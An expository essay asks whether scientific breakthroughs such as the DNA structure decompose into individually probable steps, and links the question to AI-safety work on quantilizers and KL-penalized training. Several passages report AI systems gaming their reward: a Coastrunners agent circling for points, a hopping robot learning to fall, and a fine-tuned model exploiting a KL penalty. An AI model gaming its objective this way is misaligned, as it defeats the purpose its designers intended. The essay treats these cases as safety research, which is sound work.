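# Whether scientific breakthroughs decompose into individually unsurprising steps

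## The question and the mildly optimizing systems that raise it

Many scientific discoveries look nearly impossible to guess in one attempt but fairly ordinary as a sequence of steps. The structure of DNA, the molecule that carries genes, is a well-documented case. James Watson and Francis Crick published it in April 1953. Two chains wind round each other in a helix and run in opposite directions. Their sugar-phosphate backbones lie on the outside, and flat molecules called bases pair on the inside, adenine with thymine and guanine with cytosine. A biochemist in 1945 who had to write down the structure in one attempt would almost certainly have failed, because they would have needed to get the number of chains, their direction, the position of the backbones and the pairing rule all correct.

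Watson and Crick reached the structure of DNA through smaller steps. Linus Pauling had published a helical structure for proteins in 1951, found partly by building scale models, so building models of DNA was a natural thing to try. Erwin Chargaff had measured about as much adenine as thymine in DNA, and about as much guanine as cytosine. Rosalind Franklin's X-ray work at King's College London pointed to a helix, and she had argued that the phosphates were on the outside. Crick inferred from a report of her measurements that the chains ran in opposite directions. Jerry Donohue, a chemist who shared an office with Watson and Crick, told Watson that the textbooks drew some of the bases in the wrong form. Watson then cut corrected shapes out of cardboard, moved them around on a desk, and saw that the adenine–thymine pair had the same outline as the guanine–cytosine pair. None of these steps required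 guessing the whole structure, and for most of them one can imagine another competent scientist doing the same.

Historians and psychologists of science have long argued over how far breakthroughs in general consist of individually unsurprising steps. The question also matters for AI safety, because one family of proposals would keep AI systems safe by holding them close to what people ordinarily do. Such a system could still make breakthroughs if they consist of ordinary steps, but if they need a leap, the restriction that makes the system safe also rules out much of what people would want from it.

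### Measuring surprise

A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next step. A chemist at the bench has one, at least implicitly, and so does a language model choosing its next word. A *base distribution* is the set of probabilities that a trusted source, such as a group of human experts or a model that imitates them, assigns to possible actions or plans.

The *surprisal* of an event, measured in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one over its probability. An event that is certain has a surprisal of zero bits, a fair coin landing heads has one, a one-in-a-thousand event has about 10, and a one-in-a-trillion event has about 40. Surprisal depends on what the observer knows. The pairing of adenine with thymine would have been very surprising to a chemist who had never seen Chargaff's measurements, and much less surprising to one who had.

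*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution is from another. To compare a new policy with a base distribution, we divide the probability the new policy gives each action by the probability the base gives it, take the base-2 logarithm, and average the results over the actions the new policy takes. A policy identical to the base scores zero, and one that always calls heads scores one bit against a fair coin. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, interpret KL divergence as the evidence an onlooker could expect to gain, from watching the new policy act, that the new policy and not the base was choosing. It becomes large when a policy often does something very unlikely under the base distribution, which is what safety designers worry about.

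### Mild optimizers and the quantilizer

The usual way to build a goal-directed system is to give it a score and have it find the action that scores highest. This goes wrong when the score leaves something out. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners and maximized its points by circling one spot to hit the same boost repeatedly, without finishing the race. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group in California, worked on mild optimization, which Taylor (2016) describes as the problem of designing systems that do not optimize more than they have to. Here, a *mild optimizer* is a system that pursues a goal only as far as it can while staying close to a base distribution.

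Telling a system to settle for "good enough" does not achieve this. In Taylor's example, a clever system is asked for at least 1,234,567 paper clips with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it considers may be to make as many paper clips as is physically possible, which satisfies the request.

A *quantilizer* uses both a score and a base distribution to choose an action. It ranks the possible actions by score, keeps the best-scoring fraction q of the base distribution, and picks from that fraction at random, in proportion to the base probabilities. If the base distribution describes an expert's behaviour and q is one tenth, the quantilizer acts as the expert does in the best-scoring tenth of cases. When q is 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero, it becomes an ordinary maximizer over the actions that the base distribution allows.

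The safety argument rests on the fact that cutting the distribution down to a fraction q and rescaling what remains can multiply the probability of any action by at most 1/q. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, compares the base distribution to a large heap of apples with a single rotten one, from which a random pick is very likely safe. If the heap holds a thousand apples, a random pick has a one in a thousand chance of being rotten. If someone first selects the hundred reddest apples and the rotten one is among them, a random pick from those has a one in a hundred chance, ten times as high. No way of selecting a hundred apples can raise the chance further.

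The same holds for harm of any size. If harm is never negative, then

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base distribution.

A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% is therefore at most ten times as harmful, on average, as the source it imitates, and one that draws from the top 1% is at most a hundred times as harmful. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's result, gives both cases. The limit is useful as long as ordinary behaviour seldom causes much harm, even if nobody knows what the harm is or which actions cause it. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with an equally good limit on harm earns a higher expected score. *Another view of quantilizers* explains why by imagining an adversary. The score is an estimate of what people want, accurate on average over the base distribution, and the adversary may put the errors wherever they do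 the most damage. A strategy that relies entirely on an action the base distribution hardly ever takes is vulnerable, because that action could have a huge error that barely affects the average.

Carey examined whether the guarantee holds when the part of the designer's wishes that the score omits can be good as well as bad. A version of it survives if there is an upper limit to how good that part can be. With no limit in either direction, only pure imitation keeps any guarantee. Carey also ran three small experiments with game-like tasks whose scores could be gamed, such as a simulated hopping robot that earned reward for leaning forward and learned to fall over. The quantilizers beat the maximizers on the true objective in all three. Compared with plain imitation, one quantilizer did clearly better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. These were toy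 problems with modest amounts of human play to imitate, so they are weak evidence about hard scientific work, but they do not suggest that quantilizers can easily outperform imitation.

Language-model training has used a related method, the KL penalty, which reduces a model's reward as its KL divergence from a reference model grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as penalizing the model for raising the probability of responses that the reference model found unlikely. The forum post *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* places the two methods in one mathematical family, in which the KL penalty discourages the average departure from the base and the quantilizer limits the largest. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent large-scale training runs drop the penalty, on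 the argument that a model may need to move far from its starting point to reason better.

Both methods inherit the faults of the base distribution. Cohen and colleagues show that a model that has learned to imitate trusted people must assign some probability, in unfamiliar situations, to actions those people would never take, because its training data are too limited to rule them out. A system rewarded for a high score can then make those actions more likely while increasing the KL divergence only slightly. The team fine-tuned a language model with a KL penalty and found this kind of behaviour, which they judge bad but not catastrophic.

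### Why a hard plan is out of reach

Suppose a plan would cure a disease, but the base distribution gives it a probability of one in a trillion. A quantilizer that draws from the best thousandth of plans can raise that probability by at most a factor of a thousand, so its chance of picking the plan is at most one in a billion, even if the plan has the highest score. The plan has about 40 bits of surprisal under the base distribution, and the quantilizer can remove at most about 10 of them.

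Making q smaller sacrifices safety. For an even chance of choosing the plan, q would have to be about two in a trillion, and the guarantee would then only limit expected harm to 500 billion times that of the base distribution. A quantilizer built in the obvious way, by sampling plans from an imitating model and keeping the best, would also need about a trillion samples before the right plan was likely to turn up.

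Any particular long text is very improbable, even a dull one, because the probabilities of its words multiply. The relevant figure is the combined probability of every plan that would work, however it is worded. The difficulty arises when even that total is tiny.

The property that makes these systems safe also makes them useless. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives the example of a language model asked to write what a good person would do. The model is very unlikely to take over the world and also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both outcomes are improbable under the base distribution. Asking for an unusually capable person, or picking the best of many samples, increases ability but moves away from the behaviour that people had reason to trust. A reader reasonably replied that quantilizers suit tasks that can be solved without filtering very hard, but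 a scientific breakthrough does not look like such a task, at least when the system has to choose all of it at once. Taylor had already named the choice of base distribution as the main problem, since a random draw from it has to be safe while a random draw from its top 1% has to solve the task.

The proposed solution is to choose one action at a time instead of a whole plan. A *stepwise quantilizer* applies the same procedure to each action. It ranks the possible next moves given the current situation and draws from the best tenth, say, of what an expert might do next. If a trillion-to-one plan consists of moves that are each fairly likely once the earlier ones are in place, the system could arrive at it without doing anything an expert would find odd. The small improvements permitted at each step multiply, but unfortunately the permitted harm may multiply too.

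Training offers a rough parallel. Some developers train a model in several rounds, using the model from each round as the reference for the next. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, ten such rounds produce the same result as one round with a penalty for departing from the reference that is one tenth as strong, so many small changes can add up to a large one. In the paper's experiments, however, the true quality of the answers was higher after repeated rounds than after one round with a weak penalty, so dividing the training into rounds did affect the result. The parallel is limited because these are rounds of training, not steps in a plan.

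### Unsurprising to whom, and when

Everything now depends on whether the steps really were probable, and people who call a step "unsurprising" may mean three different things.

Calling a step unsurprising may mean that a particular person, given what they knew at the time, was fairly likely to take it. A stepwise quantilizer needs steps that are unsurprising in this sense, because its base distribution typically imitates one expert choosing one next move.

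People who call a step unsurprising may mean only that somebody in the field was likely to take it, which is a much weaker claim than that any particular researcher was. If a thousand researchers each have a one in a thousand chance of trying an idea, and they choose independently, the chance that at least one of them tries it is about 63%. The idea is then likely to appear soon, even though it would have surprised almost all of them. Real researchers share teachers and textbooks, so their attempts overlap, and a thousand of them try fewer different ideas than this calculation assumes. A machine can match a crowd of researchers only if it can make very many attempts and can tell which of them succeeded.

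Or they may mean only that the step looks natural now that the answer is known. This claim gives a mild optimizer no help, and it is easy to mistake for either of the others. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the effect of knowing the answer in experiments published in 1975. Participants read the same short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. Fischhoff told some groups that a particular outcome had happened, a different one for each group, and told another group nothing about the result. People tended to rate the outcome they had heard as more probable than the uninformed group did, whichever one it was. The difference remained even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know the result.

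Fischhoff called this creeping determinism, and psychologists now call it *hindsight bias*. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* distinguishes three parts, any of which can occur without the others: misremembering one's own earlier forecast, feeling that the outcome was bound to happen, and feeling that one could have foreseen it. A historian retelling a discovery is most at risk from the last two. On the view that *Self-related motivational aspects of hindsight bias in soccer athletes* calls cognitional, the bias persists even when people have been warned about it. Its size may vary, though. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, reproduced the effect. They also reversed the usual order by asking for a hindsight judgement first and a foresight judgement second,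 and the foresight probabilities were lower.

The story of DNA needs the same caution, because the list of moves at the start of this section leaves out the wrong ones. In late 1951 Watson and Crick built a model with three chains and the phosphates in the middle, and Franklin pointed out that it could not be right. Early in 1953 Pauling and Robert Corey published a structure with the same two errors. Pauling had far more experience of model building than Watson or Crick, though he had not seen Franklin's best photographs. Most chemists would have picked him to solve the problem, and even for him the likely next step was a mistake.

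## How an improbable outcome can be made of probable steps

The *chain rule* of probability theory connects the probability of a whole sequence with the probabilities of its steps. The chance of getting every step is the chance of the first, multiplied by the chance of the second given the first, then by the chance of the third given the first two, and so on:

P(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

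The chance of drawing an ace from a shuffled pack is 4 in 52. With one ace gone, the chance of drawing another is 3 in 51, then 2 in 50, then 1 in 49. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 270,725 chance of drawing four aces in a row. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of probability, so the surprisal of the hand is the sum of the surprisals of the draws. These are about 3.7, 4.1, 4.6 and 5.6 bits, which add up to about 18 bits.

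Earlier steps in a discovery can greatly change the probabilities of later ones, as Donohue's correction did for the pairing of the bases in DNA. The chain rule multiplies the probability of each step given the steps before it. A sequence can therefore be very improbable at the outset even though no step was improbable when someone took it.

### Twelve steps at one in ten

Suppose a discovery takes twelve steps, and a competent person has a one in ten chance of taking each step once the earlier ones are in place. Each step has about 3.3 bits of surprisal. The whole sequence has about 40 bits, which corresponds to a probability of one in a trillion.

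How long a search takes depends on when the searcher finds out about mistakes. Suppose a sequence has 12 steps, and each attempt at a step has a one-in-ten chance of being right. A searcher who can test only complete sequences needs about 10¹² attempts on average. One who can recognize and keep each right step needs about ten attempts per step, or 120 in all. At one attempt a second, the first search takes more than 31,000 years and the second takes two minutes. In general, with n steps of probability p, checking each step separately reduces the average number of attempts from 1/pⁿ to n/p.

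The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrated the same difference with a safe whose lock has ten dials with a hundred settings each. A burglar who tries whole combinations will go through about 50 billion billion of them on average, half the total, before the safe opens. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs about 500 trials. Simon thought people find proofs in much the same way. They transform what they already have, continue if the result seems closer to the goal, and turn back if it doesn't.

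Simon attributed efficient problem solving to feedback from the current attempt and experience with similar problems. In the twelve-step example, experience raises the probability of each step to one in ten; without it, the probability might be one in a thousand. Feedback lets the searcher work on the steps separately, so that a failure at one step doesn't mean repeating the others.

Computer scientists have a version of this result for search programs. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, start from a program that explores a branching set of options, guided by a policy. The program is guaranteed to find a solution within a number of steps roughly equal to the solution's depth divided by the probability the policy gives to the path. They then let the program start new searches from promising points along the way. If the original search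 takes time T and there are q well-placed restarting points, the new time is at best of the order of q times the q-th root of T. If T is one trillion and q is twelve, this expression equals 120.

Someone who gets only one attempt at each step still has one chance in a trillion of completing them all. The odds improve when they can retry a failed step or choose among several candidates. A stepwise quantilizer's power therefore depends on how much selection it may apply at each step.

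### The weasel program and its target

A well-known demonstration comes from evolutionary biology. In *The Blind Watchmaker*, Richard Dawkins (1986) asked how long a monkey at a typewriter would need to produce the line "Methinks it is like a weasel" from *Hamlet*. The line has 28 characters, counting spaces, and the keyboard has 27 keys (26 letters and a space bar), so there are 27²⁸, or about 10⁴⁰, possible lines of that length. Dawkins estimated that a computer typing whole lines at random would take about 10³⁰ years.

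Dawkins then wrote a program that started from a random line and made many copies of it, with occasional errors. It kept the copy that most resembled the target and repeated the process with that one. Three runs reached the target in 43, 64 and 41 generations. Each generation involved testing many copies, so the number of lines tested was larger, but it was still tiny compared with 10⁴⁰. The first run took about half an hour on a computer of the time. Dawkins called this method cumulative selection, because each attempt builds on the best one so far, to distinguish it from the typing monkey's single-step selection, in which each attempt starts from nothing.

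The obvious objection is that the program is given the answer, because it ranks lines of gibberish by comparing them with the finished sentence. Dawkins acknowledged this and called the model misleading in important ways, since evolution has no distant target and selects only for survival and reproduction in the present. He later wrote a program with no stored target, which drew branching figures from nine numerical "genes", and a person chose which figure would breed.

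Wilf and Ewens (2010) made the same assumption in a more mathematical setting in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, which answers the claim that evolution has not had enough time to produce complex organisms. They modelled a genome as a word of 20,000 letters from an alphabet of 40, where the guesser tries every letter at once and then learns which ones are right. Guessing the whole word afresh each round would take 40 to the power 20,000 rounds on average, a number with more than 32,000 digits. Keeping the correct letters reduces the average to roughly 390. Guessing all the letters at once is even faster than guessing them in order, but it requires that each letter can be judged without the others, and the steps of a discovery often can't be judged separately.

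The objection is serious for discovery, because a chemist in 1951 had no instrument that counted how many features of a model matched the true structure of DNA. Simon's safe answers part of the objection, because the burglar doesn't know the combination but hears a click when a dial is set correctly. Experiments can also reveal part of an unknown answer. The X-ray pattern of a DNA fibre depends on the real structure, so people who did not know the structure could still compare a model with the pattern and reject the model if it didn't fit. But Simon's safe clicks only because it is faulty. With a sound lock, a burglar who has nine dials right learns no more than one who has none right. Some scientific problems are like the sound lock, since several changes have to be correct before any improvement appears.

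Machine learning experiments can directly test how much intermediate help matters. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to read sixteen binary digits and answer with sixteen pairs of digits. The first digit of each pair can be anything, but the second must record whether the number of ones so far, counting both the input and the first digits, is odd or even. A model that guesses gets the whole answer right about once in 65,000 attempts. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the model failed to learn the task and earned only the small reward for correct formatting. The researchers then showed it most of a correct answer, rewarded it for finishing it correctly, and revealed less as it improved. With this help, the model learned the task in under 700 rounds of training.

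The method also improved results on school and competition mathematics for models with little previous training, but not for models that had already had extensive instruction. Like the weasel program, it requires someone to already have a correct solution to reveal. The experiment shows how much a chain of checkable steps helps a learner, but not that an unsolved problem will provide one.

### Why the bare claim is trivial

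Without further conditions, almost anything, including a breakthrough, can be described as a series of individually probable steps. Any scientific paper is a string of words, and most of the words are fairly predictable from the ones before them.

In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how predictable English text is. They gave four language models long passages of real text and recorded the probability each model assigned to the next token, the short chunk of text that a model reads or writes at one time. Predictions kept improving as the models were given more of a passage, up to about 10,000 characters. The researchers argue that once the general nature of a web document is known, the remaining uncertainty must be below half a bit per character, or a few bits per word.

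One of the models divided web text into tokens averaging 4.79 characters. At a round figure of half a bit per character, a typical token would have about 2.4 bits of surprisal, or a probability of roughly one in five, which makes it more likely than any step in the twelve-step example. But a page of 3,000 characters at the same rate has 1,500 bits, so its probability is about one in 10⁴⁵⁰. A page announcing the structure of DNA and a page about somebody's holiday could both have these figures, so they don't measure how hard either page was to write.

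Dawkins made a related point with a bicycle lock that has 4,096 positions. Each position has a 1 in 4,096 chance of coming up when someone spins the wheels, but only the combination that opens the lock, which the manufacturer chose in advance, is remarkable. So we need to explain only the improbability of meeting a standard that somebody could have stated beforehand, such as fitting the X-ray evidence or proving the theorem.

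Smaller steps do not support the claim either, because anyone can divide a leap into small steps on paper. Suppose a locked box opens to one number out of about a trillion. Written in binary, the number has forty digits, and each digit has a probability of one half, given the ones before it. Guessing the number now takes forty steps, each no more surprising than a coin toss, but it is exactly as hard as before because the guesser cannot tell whether the first digit is right until all forty are in place.

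A sensible division into steps has to follow the points where a person could stop and judge the work, such as an experiment, a lemma in a proof or a physical model. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested a measure of this kind for proofs, based on the hints an expert would need.

### Several routes to one outcome

The chain rule gives the probability of one route to an outcome, but most outcomes can be reached by more than one route. The probability of the outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the separate routes to it, so it is at least as large as the probability of any single route and often far larger.

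Suppose two of the ten options at each stage of the twelve-step example lead towards the goal, and either one leaves the searcher equally well placed. There are now 2¹², or 4,096, successful routes. Each still has a probability of one in a trillion, but the chance of following any successful route is one in 244 million, or about 28 bits instead of 40. A searcher who can check each step now needs about 60 attempts instead of 120.

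The puzzle that Amani and colleagues used has this structure. Half of the digits in an answer are free, so each input has 65,536 correct answers. A random guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of matching a particular correct answer, but one chance in 65,536 of being correct. The free digits therefore halve the surprisal, from 32 bits to 16.

Histories of science usually follow the route that somebody took to a discovery. The surprisal of that route is an upper limit on the surprisal of the discovery, and may be far higher if other people could have made the discovery another way. Watson found the base pairs with cardboard shapes, but a chemist who started from Chargaff's ratios and worked out which bases could bond would have found the same pairs.

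### What the claim has to include

Three conditions turn the decomposition claim into something that evidence could refute:

1. **Small steps.** No step exceeds a stated cap on surprisal, judged by a base distribution that reflects what people knew at the time.
2. **An affordable number.** The steps, and the attempts that each one takes, fit within the time and money available.
3. **A progress signal.** Evidence available at the time shows whether a step has brought the goal nearer.

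They follow from a short calculation. If every attempt is a fresh draw, a step with s bits of surprisal takes 2ˢ attempts on average. With a reliable signal after every step, the searcher pays for each step separately, and the total is

2^s₁ + 2^s₂ + … + 2^sₙ.

When a signal confirms each correct step, a searcher needs about 2^s₁ + 2^s₂ + … + 2^sₙ tries, where sᵢ is the surprisal of step i in bits. If no step exceeds c bits, this total is at most n × 2ᶜ. Without signals, the searcher has to get every step right at once, which takes about 2^(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) tries. The number of tries then depends only on the total surprisal, whereas with signals it also depends heavily on how the surprisal is divided among the steps. The following cases, which all total about 40 bits, show how much the division matters.

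| How the 40 bits are divided | Average attempts with a signal after every step |
|---|---|
| One step at one in a trillion | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Two steps at one in a million | 2,000,000 |
| One step at one in a million and six at one in ten | 1,000,060 |
| Four steps at one in a thousand | 4,000 |
| Twelve steps at one in ten | 120 |
| Forty steps at one in two | 80 |

A signal doesn't help when there is only one step, because there is nothing to keep until the search is over. In the case with seven steps, which is the most instructive for a historian, the six ordinary steps account for only 60 of the million or so attempts, and the seventh accounts for the rest. Showing that most steps towards a discovery were unsurprising therefore establishes little if another was a leap. Averaging surprise across steps can also hide a leap. Scheibner and colleagues found that even in everyday text,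 many tokens are almost certain while a small share are very surprising. The cap on surprise therefore has to apply to the largest step rather than to the average.

Orseau and colleagues proved that no search method can avoid this. They considered a tree in which every point offers two options and some points, which they call clues, indicate that the solution may be near. If there are q clues, each up to a levels beyond an earlier one, and the solution is equally likely to be anywhere within a levels of a clue, any search method needs at least (q + 1) × 2^(a−1) steps on average. Adding one level to the maximum gap a doubles this minimum, which is about the same effect as doubling the number of clues.

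The number of steps still matters because each attempt takes time. If each attempt is an experiment that takes a month, the 120 attempts in the twelve-step example would take one laboratory ten years. Four steps, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, would take it more than three centuries.

A very long sequence can fail even when each step is nearly certain. Simon imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who build watches of about a thousand parts and often have to stop to answer the telephone. Tempus's unfinished watches fall apart whenever he puts them down. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption while he adds each part, he finishes only about 44 of every million watches he starts. Hora builds stable units of about ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so he loses only a few parts when he is interrupted. Simon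 estimated that Tempus would take about four thousand times as long per watch. He argued that in problem solving, partial results that people can recognize as progress play the same role as Hora's stable units. He also warned that his example of a safe whose dials click at the correct setting may exaggerate the reduction in trials when taken as a model of biological evolution, because it assumes that all possible arrangements are equally probable.

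Real progress signals are also less reliable than clicks. Suppose that at every stage of the twelve-step example the evidence favours one wrong option as well as the right one, and that the wrong branches keep looking just as promising. A searcher who follows every promising option has to examine about 41,000 options and ends with 4,096 candidates to test. That is far more than 120 attempts but far fewer than a trillion, so even a poor signal can greatly shorten a search.

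Orseau and colleagues give a more extreme case, a search tree a hundred levels deep with a single solution among 2¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10³⁰) end points. The tree has a thousand clues halfway down, 999 of them misleading. A program that finds all the clues and then searches below each one visits at most about 2 × 10¹⁸ points. They note that programs that concentrate on the first rewarding branch they find can take an extremely long time to recover if it is the wrong one.

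A searcher must also be able to recognize the signal. In the model, a clue is visible as soon as the program reaches it, but scientists may have the evidence for years before anyone sees what it supports. Chargaff's ratios were in print by 1950, but chemists could at first read them without taking them as a sign that the bases pair.

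## Discovery as blind variation and selective retention

In 1960 the American psychologist Donald T. Campbell published a theory that people make discoveries by producing ideas without knowing which will work, testing them, and keeping the ones that pass. He called this *blind variation and selective retention* and believed that every real gain in knowledge depends on it. In his theory, discovery depends mostly on recognizing good ideas and little on having them. *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022) traces the idea to the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain, who wrote in 1855 that the only hope of success lay in making more experiments. Linus Pauling, who himself published an incorrect three-chain model of DNA, advised a student to "have lots of ideas and throw away the bad ones".

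### What "blind" means

Campbell never strictly defined "blind", but *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (Simonton, 2013) quotes the two properties he listed. First, the ideas a person tries do not depend on the conditions of the moment. Second, a correct idea is no more likely to occur at one point in a series of attempts than at another, and no more likely to occur at all than a particular wrong idea. Campbell added that a new attempt does not correct the previous one. If a person's attempts do seem to be getting closer to the answer, some other process must already be testing partial answers and guiding the search.

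A search is blind when the searcher does not know in advance which options will work, even if the search is not random. Someone who has lost a ring in a field may walk it in strips from one hedge to the other. The route is fully planned, but the search is blind because the walker has no idea which strip holds the ring. The options also need not be equally probable. A chemist may always try the bottles on the nearest shelf first, and the search is still blind if a bottle's place on the shelf has nothing to do with whether its contents will work. Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist at the University of California, Davis, and the theory's main advocate since the 1980s, used to treat "blind" as "random" and call the theory Darwinian. He has since withdrawn both descriptions and points out that Campbell's article did not cite Darwin.

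### Simonton's formula

Simonton describes an idea with three numbers between 0 and 1, all of which concern one person's state of mind. The initial probability p is how likely the person is to come up with the idea at the start. The utility u is how useful the idea turns out to be. The third number, v, is how far the person knew that utility before testing the idea. The idea's creativity is then

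c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v).

In Simonton's example, an idea has a low initial probability (p = 0.1), works well (u = 0.9) and began as an informed hunch (v = 0.5). Its creativity is (1 − p) × u × (1 − v), or 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, which is about 0.41. Because the three factors are multiplied, creativity is zero if any of them is zero. A bank safe made of soap bubbles is original but scores zero because it is useless. A useful idea also scores zero if the person was already certain it would work.

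Blindness in this version is 1 − v, so it comes in degrees. Simonton applies it to the last step in the discovery of DNA's structure. Watson had four possible base pairings and knew that one of them should fit, so v was about a quarter for each. If Watson was equally likely to try any of them first, the right pairing had only two bits of surprisal. But there were only four candidates because earlier steps had ruled out many others. Simonton also says that Watson did not use Chargaff's ratios, which would have made the search much less blind.

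The formula cannot count as evidence for the theory, because (1 − v) is part of the definition of creativity. Any highly creative idea must therefore be blind, whatever scientists actually do. Gary Cziko, who supports Campbell, accepts in *Without Miracles* that a theory of this kind may be true by definition, but thinks it can also be stated in a form that evidence could refute.

### Poor ideas and good tests

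If Campbell is right, a search can succeed even when most of the ideas at each step are wrong, as long as the tests are good. Suppose a discovery takes twelve steps, one idea in a hundred is right at each step, and the searcher adopts the first idea that passes a test. The test always passes a right idea. If it also passes one wrong idea in ten, only about 9% of the adopted ideas are right, and the chance of getting all twelve right is about one in three trillion. If it passes only one wrong idea in a thousand, 91% of the adopted ideas are right, and the chance of getting all twelve right rises to about 32%. The ideas are equally good in both cases, but with the stricter test the searcher examines about 1,100 of them over the twelve steps instead of 110, and adopts far fewer wrong ones.

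This complicates the notion of an unsurprising step. Nobody could have said in advance which of the hundred ideas would pass, so the successful one had between six and seven bits of surprisal. Yet working through a hundred candidates is ordinary laboratory work. Thomas Edison searched for a lamp filament this way. A filament had to meet several requirements at once, and many candidates failed on one of them, such as durability. A stepwise quantilizer could run a search like Edison's if each test is something an expert might well do next. It could not go straight to the right filament, and it would need the time and materials for all the failures.

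Liane Gabora, a psychologist and one of the theory's main critics, objects to how it treats failed ideas. Gabora (2013) describes the theory as one in which a person alters an idea in many ways, selects the best versions and repeats the process. In *Probing the mind behind the (literal and figurative) lightbulb*, Gabora (2015) argues that usefulness depends on context, and that an idea that seems useless may lead to the next one. If so, a strict test can do harm by rejecting such ideas. Good retention then requires judging where an idea might lead, which is much harder than checking whether a filament burns out.

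### What scientific careers show

If scientists cannot tell which of their ideas will succeed, the number of successes should depend heavily on the number of attempts. Simonton proposed in the 1980s that the share of a person's works that become hits does not depend on how many works the person produces. Under this *equal-odds rule*, a scientist who publishes twice as many papers as a colleague has on average twice as many hits and twice as many failures.

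The largest body of evidence concerns when in a career high-impact work appears. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reconstructed the careers of physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010. Its main results cover 2,887 physicists with at least ten papers, a career of at least twenty years and no gap of more than five years between papers. It measured impact by citations in the ten years after publication and identified each physicist's most cited paper.

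A scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their publications. For someone with 50 papers, the first, the thirtieth and the last each had about a 2% chance of being the most cited. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn did his prizewinning work after Yale had forced him to retire. Physicists tend to publish their most cited paper in the first twenty years of their careers, but researchers could explain this by the larger number of papers physicists published in those years. When the researchers shuffled the citation counts among each person's papers, the timing of the top paper did not detectably differ from that in the real careers (P = 0.70). Citations did not build up across the papers before the top one or stay high in those after it. The pattern also held in six other fields, including biology, chemistry and economics.

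Timing was random, but scientists differed in how many citations their papers tended to receive. Sinatra and colleagues fitted a model in which a paper's citations equal Q × p, where Q is specific to the scientist and p (unrelated to Simonton's p) is the luck of the project. The variance of log p was more than four times that of log Q. But Q was roughly constant through most careers and made a large difference. A physicist with a Q of 1.2 would need about 100 papers for the best one to reach 30 citations, whereas one with a Q of 10 could expect the best of the same number of papers to reach about 250.

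These results do not support the strict equal-odds rule. The model implies a correlation of about 0.34 between the logarithms of Q and of the number of papers, so physicists who wrote more papers also tended to write somewhat better-cited ones. Several other studies have challenged the rule too, and Simonton now says that it was never a proper test of Campbell's theory. Campbell was writing about single thoughts, whereas a published paper contains many ideas that have already passed its author's own tests.

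The random timing of a scientist's best paper is also weaker evidence than it looks. It fits the theory because scientists who could foresee their hits might be expected to get better at choosing projects. But even if scientists knew exactly how good each project was and always took the best one available, their best papers would still come at random times if great opportunities arrived at random. Citations raise a further doubt. In Northeastern University's *New study*, Roberta Sinatra said that Q measures how the scientific community sees someone's output and may partly reflect where they worked or their gender.

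### The case for ordinary thinking

Robert Weisberg, a psychologist at Temple University, has argued for decades that creative people mostly use what they know. In *Rethinking Creativity*, he rejects what he calls the genius view, on which exceptional minds leap into the unknown. One of his examples is a shopping cart that the design firm IDEO produced in a week for American television. The team of about twenty encouraged wild ideas, banned criticism during brainstorming, and filled the walls with hundreds of notes. The cart looked radically new, but for each novel part Weisberg asks what problem it addressed and where the solution might have come from. Shoppers were leaving their carts in one place and walking to the shelves, so the new cart had removable baskets. Children were falling out of the seat, so it had a seat like a high chair with a safety bar. On this analysis, the wild ideas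 contributed little to the result.

Weisberg (2020), in *Case Studies of Creativity*, extends the argument to major advances and predicts from it that analytic thinking, especially analogy, should appear in every case of creative work, and that ordinary people should be capable of such thinking. The discovery of DNA's structure fits well, because Pauling's work on proteins had already pointed Watson and Crick in roughly the right direction.

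Herbert Simon took the argument further by writing programs that made discoveries. He held that discovery is a rational process that people can study, and the philosopher Stephen Downes notes that this put him at odds with Karl Popper and the logical empiricists. The programs use *heuristics*, rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing success. BACON, which Simon developed with Pat Langley and others, searches tables of numbers for laws. It tries the ratio of two quantities if they rise together, or their product if one rises as the other falls, and reports a law when a combination stays constant.

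BACON finds Kepler's third law from each planet's distance D from the Sun and the time P it takes to orbit. The steps are easy to follow with three planets if the Earth's distance and year are both set to 1.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

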